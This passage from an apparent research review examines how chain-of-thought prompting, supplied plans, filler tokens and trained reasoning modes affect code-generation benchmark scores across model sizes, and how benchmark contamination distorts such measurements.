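| Writer of the reasoning | Consistency (%) | Average pass@1 of the ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, 130B | 86.6 | 26.5 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 82.3 | 27.2 |
| COTTON, 7B | 93.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini | 91.5 | 33.0 |
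| GPT-3.5 | 93.3 | 36.0 |

COTTON's plans were more useful than those of ChatGLM, a model more than 18 times its size, so a small model can learn to write decent plans. But the consistency measure evidently misses something that affects pass rates, because COTTON and GPT-3.5 tie on it, yet the ten models solved 5 percentage points more of the tasks with GPT-3.5's reasoning. GPT-3.5 also judged the consistency of its own text.

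### Good and bad plans in the same format

These models were weak, and nearly any competent plan was better than their own. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the six newer models from their prompt comparison, on the multilingual version of HumanEval. GPT-5-Mini wrote one set of plans, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for planning wrote the other. Both followed the same template, analysing the problem, then choosing an algorithm, handling edge cases and outlining the code.

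GPT-5-Mini's plans raised average pass@1 from 71.9% with direct prompting to 76.7%, a gain of 4.7 points. The 7B model's plans lowered it to 69.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. These averages give too much weight to dynamically typed languages such as Python, because most figures labelled "statically typed" cover all twelve languages. Counting each language once gives a gain of about 5.2 points for GPT-5-Mini's plans and a loss of about 2.2 points for the 7B model's.

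GPT-3.5 gained 15 points from the better plans, while GPT-5 lost 1.5. The worse plans lowered the scores of every model except GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 lost about 4 points. Jin and colleagues write that the medium-sized models detect and reject poor guidance. But those models lost 2 to 4 points with the worse plans, and a model that rejected a plan should score about as well as it does without one.

The better plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens compared with 150, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of quality from that of length. Length alone seems to add little. On the six Python benchmarks, short plans by GPT-5-Mini, in the style of the earlier self-planning method, raised the average from 53.8% to 57.7%. Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used about ten times as many tokens and raised it only to 58.5%.

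The most striking case is GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. It solved 68.3% of the tasks both with direct prompting and when told to think step by step, but 95.7% when given DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which equals GPT-5's score. However, reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens may well include draft code, in which case GPT-3.5 needed to do little more than copy it.

### Text without content

The 7B model's plans gave the coding models 150 more tokens to process but still hurt their performance, so extra computation is not enough by itself. Experiments with filler tokens test the computation explanation more directly by putting meaningless symbols, such as dots or a list of numbers, between a question and its answer.

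Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained transformers with 34 million parameters on an artificial task, deciding whether any three items in a list of digit groups added up to zero, ignoring carries. With lists of 12 items, models that answered at once were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, while models that had dots before the answer were always right.

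The dots helped only after a particular kind of training, which had to include worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. When each step depended on the one before, the models did not learn to use the dots. This fits the theory of transformers, since dots add only parallel calculations.

Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this with prompts containing five solved examples with filler. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate results from the models' activations at the filler positions. Scale doesn't guarantee the effect, since the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained only 4 points on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

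*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that different models benefit from different filler tokens. It also cautions that inserting tokens shifts positions and attention patterns, so the gains may not come from extra computation alone.

None of these experiments involves writing code. They show that reasoning text could help a large model partly through its length, but a row of dots probably helps less before a long program than before a one-word answer. Replacing a coding plan with an equally long row of dots would be a useful test.

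### Text with mistakes

If models use the content of their reasoning, mistakes in it should lead to wrong answers. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this by giving 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K and asking them to finish it. In one version, they changed the result of a calculation, for example to 9 × 4 = 15.

Among Mistral's models, inserting a calculation error into the reasoning lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 29 at 8 billion and 8 at 675 billion. The four open models with more than 100 billion parameters lost 3 to 8 points. Small models mostly carried the wrong number forward, while larger ones often redid the calculation. Adding irrelevant remarks to a correct solution lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Each condition used just 100 problems, but the large losses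 are far too big to be explained by noise.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern when researchers alter the reasoning a model has produced. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that larger models recovered better from these changes on mathematics, science and logic problems, and that early changes did more damage. Paraphrasing the reasoning also lowered accuracy. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, which seem to help models notice and correct mistakes, so the wording can matter as well as the steps.

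A large model can catch a wrong sum in the reasoning text by redoing it, but this robustness may not carry over to code, because a wrong choice of algorithm is harder to notice. The code models that Pan, Sun and colleagues tested did much worse when given comments for the wrong problem.

Other evidence on code comes from checking plans that models wrote themselves. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from three reasoning models. After correct reasoning, 185 of 241 programs passed (77%), compared with 25 of 782 after faulty reasoning (3%). These percentages are rough estimates of a and b. The estimate of b is probably too low, because the reviewers could see the test results when they judged the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on one benchmark, their verdicts matched the test results in all 230 cases.

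A smaller review of contest problems found nearly the same split. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had a medal-winning competitive programmer judge 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 15 correct plans, 12 led to accepted programs, and none of the 7 incorrect plans did. Models probably write bad plans mostly for problems they would fail anyway, so neither review proves that the bad plan caused the failure. Still, there is little sign that even strong models produce a correct program after planning the wrong algorithm.

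### How much of a larger model's lead comes from its plans

Jin and colleagues also gave the same GPT-5-Mini plans to a smaller and a larger model, using three pairs of models and four Python benchmarks. In 174 cases only one model of the pair passed, and in 117 of these it was the larger one. The larger model passed in 46 of the 60 such cases for GPT-5 and GPT-3.5, and in 50 of the 73 for the two Qwen2.5-Coder models. For the two Qwen3-Coder models it passed in 21 of 41, although it has 16 times as many parameters as the smaller one.

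The researchers sorted the failures by type:

| Error | Smaller model failed | Larger model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Data types, indices or edge cases | 71 | 36 |
| Code does not match the reasoning | 32 | 5 |
| Incomplete logic | 10 | 12 |
| Other | 6 | 2 |

These rows add up to 119 and 55, slightly different from the paper's other count. A mismatch between reasoning and code accounts for 27% of the smaller models' failures and 9% of the larger models'. That suggests larger models follow plans more closely, but the category also includes ordinary slips such as a missing import. The most common errors are ones any weaker programmer might make, with or without a plan.

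The 117 wins therefore don't show that larger models make better use of reasoning, because those models might have won at least as often without any plan. The direct scores suggest that they did. On the same benchmarks, the larger models solved about 177 more tasks than the smaller ones with direct prompting, but only about 60 more with shared plans.

Planning probably accounts for less than two-thirds of the larger models' advantage. The smaller models solved 73 more tasks with the plans than without them, but the larger models solved 46 fewer, so part of the lead disappeared because GPT-5-Mini's plans made the larger models worse. The low ceilings on benchmarks such as MBPP would also have kept the larger models from pulling ahead.

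Harder problems give a different picture. Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models on 83 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote C++ programs directly, after a plan of its own, and after a correct plan by the problem's author or tester. These are the pass rates for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Direct | Own plan | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
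| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.0 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.7 | 27.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |

Having models write a plan first made no difference on average. Eight models gained, ten lost and one stayed the same. Expert plans added 14.5 points, so finding the right algorithm was a major obstacle. The weakest models gained least from these plans, and even with the right algorithm in the prompt, the average model failed more than 60% of the problems.

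Here the larger model's lead grew when both models were given the same expert plan. GPT-OSS-120B solved 6 more problems than GPT-OSS-20B with direct prompting and 10 more with expert plans. For the two Llama models, which also differ in version, the lead grew from 1 problem to 6. Neither increase is large enough to rule out chance.

Results with expert plans may also understate how well models can follow instructions, because the experts wrote for people who already know the standard techniques. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own plans than with the experts'. When Hadhoud and colleagues gave three other models plans written by stronger models, the three always did at least as well as with their own plans.

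How much of the scale effect comes from planning therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. On short functions, small models can usually turn a good plan into working code, so much of a larger model's advantage comes from choosing a better approach. On contest problems, larger models are probably also better at turning a known algorithm into fast, correct code. "Let's think step by step" doesn't give a model a plan, so a small model that gains nothing from the prompt on HumanEval may still be able to use good reasoning if it is supplied.

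## Switching a trained reasoning mode on and off

Developers can train a model to write better reasoning itself, instead of giving it better reasoning. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, a trained ability to work on a problem at length before answering. Users can switch this mode off in some models, so researchers can test the same model with and without it.

### How training changes the reasoning

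Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the reasoning it writes resembles explanations from its training data, whether or not such explanations tend to lead to working programs. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, a script checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Habits that often precede correct code, such as trying an example or returning to a doubtful step, become more common even if nobody wrote demonstrations of them for the model to copy.

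Alibaba's Qwen Team describes one such procedure in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team first fine-tuned its two flagship models on long worked solutions, leaving out problems that an earlier model could solve without reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning to 3,995 problems with automatic checks. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

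$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems have to be hard but solvable. After 170 training steps, the larger flagship's score on a 2024 mathematics competition had risen from 70.1% to 85.1%.

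The team later added the off switch by fine-tuning the models on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more general tasks. When the user switches reasoning off, the chat software starts the response with an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the model has learned to answer directly after such a block.

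Comparing a model's two modes is cleaner than comparing two models, because the size, training data and stored knowledge are the same. But it measures the effect of trained reasoning, which may be far greater than the effect of adding one sentence to a prompt. Switching the mode off also doesn't return the model to its state before it learned to reason. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) warns that a Qwen3 model with the mode off might still draw on reasoning skills from its earlier training.

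Scores also depend on how the reasoning mode is switched off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested recent open models on questions about images and video. Some models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the mode on and an empty thought inserted than with the mode officially switched off.

### Qwen3 at eight sizes

The Qwen Team tested every Qwen3 model in both modes on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. The first two columns of figures are pass rates in per cent, and the others are different measures of the gain, calculated from those pass rates.

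| Model | Off | On | Gain in points | Ratio of on to off | Share of failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.6 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 9% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.6 | 33.2 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 24% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 54.2 | 32.9 | 2.5 | 42% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 57.5 | 34.7 | 2.5 | 45% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.0 | 63.5 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 49% | 4.3 |
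| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.8 | 62.6 | 32.8 | 2.1 | 47% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.3 | 65.7 | 34.4 | 2.1 | 50% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.3 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 2.0 | 55% | 4.4 |

These gains are far larger than those from any prompt in the comparisons on code writing. Whether they grow with scale depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gain rises steeply up to 4 billion parameters and then stays between 33 and 35. The ratio of the pass rate with reasoning on to the pass rate with it off falls with size, which would suggest that small models benefit most, but the share of failures removed rises with size, which would suggest that large models do.

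The last column compares odds, the number of problems solved for each problem failed. Reasoning multiplies the odds by about four at every size, with no clear trend. A fourfold increase in the odds raises a pass rate of 3.6% to 13% and one of 31.3% to 65%, close to what the smallest and the 32-billion-parameter models achieved. The differences in points gained may therefore only reflect where each model starts, and are weak evidence about whether larger models reason better. The smallest model's figure is imprecise because it solved only about one problem in 28 with the mode off. For someone who wants more working programs, the gain in points is still the most useful measure.

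The two conditions also differed in their prompts and sampling settings. With reasoning off, the Qwen Team's prompt allowed the model to return only the program, a restriction the team removed with reasoning on. The comparison therefore measures how much a model loses when it cannot reason in words at all. The team also used a presence penalty with reasoning off. This setting makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which could hurt programs because they have to repeat variable names. Even so, Qwen3-32B solved 31.3% of the problems with reasoning off, about the same as the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 30.7% with more than twice the parameters.

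Training also varied with model size. The Qwen Team used the full procedure only for the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models. The other six learned both modes by distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's outputs and then learns to match that model's token probabilities.

In an experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, the starting version solved 42.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems with reasoning on. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 52.9%, while further distillation instead raised it to 60.3% with about a tenth of the computing time. The 18-point gain from distillation is larger than the 16.5-point gap between the finished 4- and 235-billion-parameter models. The table therefore supports the claim that trained reasoning works at many sizes better than it supports the claim that size itself determines the gain.

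### The same prompt in both modes

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) switched Qwen3-32B's reasoning on and off while keeping the sampling settings the same, and ran each task five times in each mode. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro extend the original benchmarks. They require the model to write a function and then a harder one that calls it. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the faulty code, and often the failing test, and must write a repair.

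| Benchmark | Tasks | Off (%) | On (%) | Gain in points | Runs with a significant gain | Median reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 5.4 | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 1.4 | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

The significance tests are McNemar tests within each run. On HumanEval Pro, the average gain is about nine tasks. A gain of nine has a p-value just under 0.05 if reasoning fixes 13 tasks and breaks 4, but 0.06 if it fixes 14 and breaks 5. The gain could therefore be real even though it was significant in only two of the five runs, and reasoning scored higher in all five.

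The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 2.3 to 8.5 points on HumanEval Pro and from −0.8 to 3.6 on MBPP Pro. These intervals reflect only how much the five runs varied on the same tasks, so the uncertainty about new tasks is greater.

The same model gained 34 points on LiveCodeBench. It had more room to improve there, but that does not explain the whole difference, because reasoning also multiplied the odds of success by 4.2 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 2.4 on BugsInPy, 1.3 on HumanEval Pro and less than 1.1 on MBPP Pro. Contest problems may need more planning. Faulty tasks may also limit the scores, although Huang and colleagues removed four MBPP Pro tasks whose official solutions failed their tests. Three other reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro, close to Qwen3-32B's 76.5%, as we might expect if few of the tasks they failed were solvable.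 Huang and colleagues also compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each, which may have affected the scores.

Reasoning takes a lot of computation for each additional task solved. Dividing the median token count by the gain gives about 61,000 reasoning tokens per additional task on HumanEval Pro, 79,000 on BugsInPy and 159,000 on MBPP Pro, where the gain may be zero. The true figures are probably higher, because a few very long responses usually pull the average above the median.

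Models that reasoned more did not always score higher. On MBPP Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 65.7% of tasks, using about 1,450 reasoning tokens per task. Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters, solved 68.1% with reasoning off.

Huang and colleagues also labelled 104 shorter pieces of reasoning text. When the models wrote code, 43% of the labelled passages chose or developed an approach and 34% checked it. When they fixed bugs, 46% located the fault and only 5% checked a repair. These shares are approximate, because the two annotators initially agreed on only 69% of the passages. Still, checking is clearly a large part of how the models write code, and self-written plans in the earlier prompt studies rarely included so much of it.

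### How much of the reasoning text the model needs

On one HumanEval Pro task, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line solution. The complete function had already appeared in the reasoning text. Huang and colleagues tested how much of such text is necessary by cutting stored reasoning short and giving what remained to Qwen3-32B, which wrote the code with its own reasoning off. These are the pass rates on HumanEval Pro, in per cent:

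| Model that wrote the reasoning | All of the text | First 75% | First 50% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 76.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

None of the losses was statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often write more than the solution needs. Half of the reasoning text is enough for a correct program on most tasks, but partly because Qwen3-32B solves 71.1% of the tasks with no reasoning text. Over that baseline, its full reasoning text adds 5.7 points, the first half adds 3.1 and the first quarter adds 0.9. Averaged over the four models that wrote reasoning text, the first half keeps about three-quarters of the gain and the first quarter little more than a third.

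The significance tests were very unlikely to detect this. Huang and colleagues ran 180 tests and corrected for multiple comparisons, so the strongest result needed a p-value below about 0.0003. Reaching that threshold on a single benchmark run requires a net loss of at least 13 tasks, even if cutting the text never turns a failure into a pass. The largest average loss on HumanEval Pro was about 11 tasks.

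Attempts to choose a better stopping point did no better than cutting every text in half. A rule that looked for repetition removed only 2% to 6% of the text on the two code-writing benchmarks. Another rule, which stopped soon after the first complete function appeared, removed 31% to 46%, but it helped with some models' text and hurt with others'.

The experiment also resembles the earlier tests of borrowed reasoning. On both code-writing benchmarks, Qwen3-32B given the full reasoning text scored within 0.6 points of the model that had written it. On MBPP Pro, it scored 66.0% with reasoning from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, about 2 points below its own score without any reasoning. That difference is eight tasks and could be chance, but it would also fit a model that follows the reasoning it receives even when that reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

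Shortening a model's reasoning may do more harm on harder tasks. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had six reasoning models redo BigCodeBench tasks they had already solved, using fewer steps. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often preserved success on standard tasks but rarely on hard ones. However, only 14 of the 100 tasks sampled were hard, and success rates could not rise because the models had already solved every task they repeated.

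### Reasoning that never reaches the code

A model can also use all its available tokens on reasoning and produce no answer, which Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) call overflow in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*. They gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters up to 32,000 tokens per response.

Overflow was rare for most models on the short functions of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, though OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. It was much more common on contest problems, and several models overflowed on more than half of the tasks in at least one benchmark. Some models also overflowed often on CRUXEval's input-prediction tasks, where the answer is only a few tokens long, so overflow can occur without a long program.

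Of the responses that overflowed, 94% contained a loop, in which the model repeated the same passage at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. But among responses that used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens and still reached an answer, 99% contained no loop. Twist and colleagues always used greedy decoding, which may make a loop harder to leave. The Qwen Team's tests used some randomness, so these overflow rates may be higher than Qwen users would see.

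Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, found similar loops when they tested QwQ-32B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They made harder tasks by feeding one program's output into another. On tasks that required filling in a missing block of code, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 69.5% for single programs to 17.4% for pairs. In the failures they read, the models often lost track of values or repeated themselves until they reached the token limit.

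Overflow can turn a benefit into a loss. If o is the share of responses that overflow, s the pass rate among the rest and d the pass rate with reasoning off, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-o)\,s - d$$

Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks without reasoning and 60% of those where it finishes reasoning. If it always finishes, reasoning raises its pass rate by 10 points. If it overflows on 20% of the tasks, its pass rate is 48%, a loss of 2 points. The break-even overflow rate is about 17%. In practice, models overflow more on hard tasks, so s is measured on an easier set of tasks than d, and we cannot use the formula to work out how many of the lost tasks the model would otherwise have solved.

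One reason larger models might gain more from reasoning is that they finish it more often. In all six of the study's benchmark settings, overflow fell sharply from Qwen3-8B to 14B and 32B. The 8B model overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average, while the 32B model almost never did on short functions, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. Across the three Qwen models and both CRUXEval tasks, the average gain was 34 points, well above what a chain-of-thought prompt had given GPT-4. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, neither mode was consistently better. As in the prompt experiments, gains were large when a model had to predict what a program does and small on simpler code writing. But trained reasoning also brought large gains on difficult contest problems, where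 having models write their own plans had made no difference on average.

The results for the other four models are harder to interpret. Twist and colleagues switched off reasoning in these models by inserting an empty reasoning block, as they did for Qwen. But Llama-R1-8B, for example, has no official off mode, so it may never have learned to answer after an empty block. Huang and colleagues excluded the empty-block condition for similar models because it would not match Qwen's trained switch.

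Cutting off a model's reasoning worked better than instructing it to stop. When Twist and colleagues ended the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and let the model answer, CodeReason-7B's average pass rate rose by almost 20 points at the best limit. They chose that limit after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably gain less. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning.

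Prompts had much less predictable effects. A request to consider inputs, outputs and edge cases briefly, without reasoning step by step, cut Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy. That request and a request for concise reasoning each lowered Qwen3-32B's average pass rate by 17 to 19 points. An instruction to plan before solving, the closest of the tested prompts to zero-shot chain-of-thought, brought no consistent improvement. Asking a model that already reasons to reason more may therefore help little, and asking it to reason less may substantially lower its pass rate.

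### Models without an off switch

Most leading models with a documented reasoning setting no longer let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models always have reasoning available, and a request to disable it returns an error. *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the options for Anthropic's other models. The lowest setting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low", but OpenAI still offers "none" for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Google Cloud, users can't turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which are no longer Google's newest models.

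| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before a response, and not at the two highest effort settings |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort settings |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B and 26B (open models) | Yes |

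According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 did not reason by default, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning models defaulted to medium effort and had no "none" setting. Jin and colleagues could therefore reduce GPT-5's reasoning for their "direct" results but not disable it. Alibaba instead later split its largest Qwen3 model into separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, as *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* reports, so comparing the two modes no longer means comparing the same weights.

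A model may keep reasoning even when the official setting is off. In *Make No Mistakes*, an informal test with one attempt per setting, Sonnet 5.5 used all 128,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning in two of six tasks with reasoning supposedly off. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all used up the allowance on every task without starting to write the program. Six tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it isn't confined to small open models.

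Researchers cannot get a true direct-prompting baseline from a model that always reasons. A measured gain near zero, as with GPT-5, is therefore little evidence of whether reasoning helps. Telling the model not to reason may not work. Anthropic found that an instruction to answer directly usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

An instruction could still have an effect by changing how often or how long a model reasons. Anthropic's current models adjust this for each request and skip reasoning on tasks they classify as simple, but users can influence this through the prompt. Researchers who compare prompts on these models should fix the effort setting and report how many reasoning tokens each prompt produced. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a higher score comes from better reasoning or just from more of it.

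Models with a working switch allow a more informative experiment that tests them with reasoning off and on, each with and without the step-by-step instruction. The runs with reasoning off would measure the chain-of-thought gain in the original sense, and the runs with reasoning on would show whether the instruction still adds anything. The Qwen Team did not run all four conditions, and neither did Huang and colleagues or Twist and colleagues. For now, such a test would have to use open models or the smaller commercial ones, so its results might not carry over to the strongest models.

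## Audits of contamination: what memorised tasks do to the measured gain

Contamination matters for comparing prompts as well as for comparing models. A model that has memorised a task's solution may pass with or without reasoning, so a benchmark with many memorised tasks can hide the effect that reasoning has on new ones.

### How tasks get into training data

Model developers collect much of their training code from public sites such as GitHub, where copies of the benchmarks are common. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Most filters for removing such copies look for matching text, so they can miss a copy if a variable has been renamed. Looser matching can mistake different tasks for copies. For example, "return true if string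 is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but need completely different programs.

Benchmark tasks can also enter training data indirectly. Many developers train on tasks and solutions that another model wrote, and some of these closely resemble benchmark tasks. People who test a model through its developer's website or API send it benchmark tasks, which the developer may later train on. Even if no task has leaked, developers who choose between versions of a model by their HumanEval scores will tend to pick one that happens to suit HumanEval.

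### Searching the training data

The most direct audit looks for the benchmark's solutions in the training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack. They compared each official solution with passages throughout the training files and kept the 500 that needed the fewest character edits to match it. They then used a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and layout to compare those passages with the solution. They counted a task as seen if either method found a perfect match.

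By this measure, the Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP, and the Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%. The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks. Models trained on the Stack did much better on the seen tasks (pass rates in per cent):

| Model | Benchmark | Seen in the Stack | Not seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 7B | MBPP | 63.5 | 30.3 |
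| StarCoderBase 15.5B | MBPP | 71.2 | 33.8 |
| StarCoderBase 7B | HumanEval | 64.5 | 23.3 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | HumanEval | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| CodeGen-NL 16B (trained on the Pile) | MBPP | 11.5 | about 21.7 |

The last row checks whether the seen tasks were simply easier, since easy tasks have short, common solutions. CodeGen-NL, whose training data contained only 2 of the 104 seen MBPP tasks, did worse on those 104 than on the rest, which suggests they were not easier. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval because the two collections contain mostly the same solutions.

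A match doesn't prove that a model memorised the task. The plagiarism detector gave a perfect score to a function that counts numbers at or below zero, although the official solution counts numbers at or above zero. The search may also have missed matches, since it covered only part of each collection and one solution per task. The estimate depends heavily on the method. With a different detection tool, Dai and colleagues flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set.

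Overlap with public code remains a problem for current benchmarks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole codebases in 186 tasks based on public GitHub repositories, and measures how many 12-token sequences their code shares with the originals. Some models exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight others never did. Even when overlap was high, the model was far from certain to solve the task.

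### Scores before and after a cutoff

Auditors who can't see a model's training data can compare its scores on older and newer problems. On LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems, Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model had a pass@1 of about 60% on problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, the month the model was released. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

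Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so small changes mean little, but a fall from 60% to 0% is too large to be chance. Greater difficulty alone does not explain the fall, because models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 showed no comparable drop on the later problems. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode in particular.

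Release dates can't rule out contamination in the Qwen Team's comparison of reasoning modes, because its LiveCodeBench problems predate the release of Qwen3.

### Rewritten tasks

A third kind of audit changes the tasks and checks whether scores fall. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, used a language model to turn existing benchmark tasks into new ones. Across 51 models, scores fell by an average of 39.4% compared with HumanEval, and the ranking of the models changed considerably. But scores could also fall because the new tasks are harder. The same applies to Fang and colleagues' chained programs, which are new but also require more steps.

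Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, tried to keep the difficulty constant by changing only the story around a task. For example, a task about splitting a string into words became one about finding keywords in social media posts. The original solution and tests still apply. To check that the method detects leakage, they deliberately trained small models on the benchmark. These are the chances that at least one of three attempts passes, in per cent:

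| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the benchmark | 82 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the benchmark | 88 | 24 |

Training on the leaked tasks raised scores enormously on the original wording and slightly lowered them on the rewrites. Models without this training also did a few points worse on the rewrites, some of which were faulty or wordy, so a small drop is not a sign of leakage.

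Among models in general use, Chen and colleagues singled out the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for doing unusually well on the original tasks of both HumanEval and MBPP. They also tested the instruction-tuned version, which Jin and colleagues used in their prompt comparison, but did not single it out.

Rewording doesn't always remove the benefit of memorisation. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems known to be in their training data. Made to answer without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 49.3% of the original MATH questions, 43.1% of reworded versions, and 31.3% of versions with both new wording and new numbers. A model that does well on reworded coding tasks may still have learned from the leaked originals.

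### What WizardCoder's scores suggest

WizardCoder 34B beat its base model, Code Llama 34B, by almost 20 points on HumanEval but showed no clear advantage on CRUXEval, where Gu and colleagues measured these scores:

| Model | Input prediction (%) | Output prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Code Llama Python 34B | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 42.8 | 41.2 |

Code Llama Python is probably the fairer baseline, because the WizardCoder version tested has "Python" in its name. WizardCoder gained about 1 point over that model on each task.

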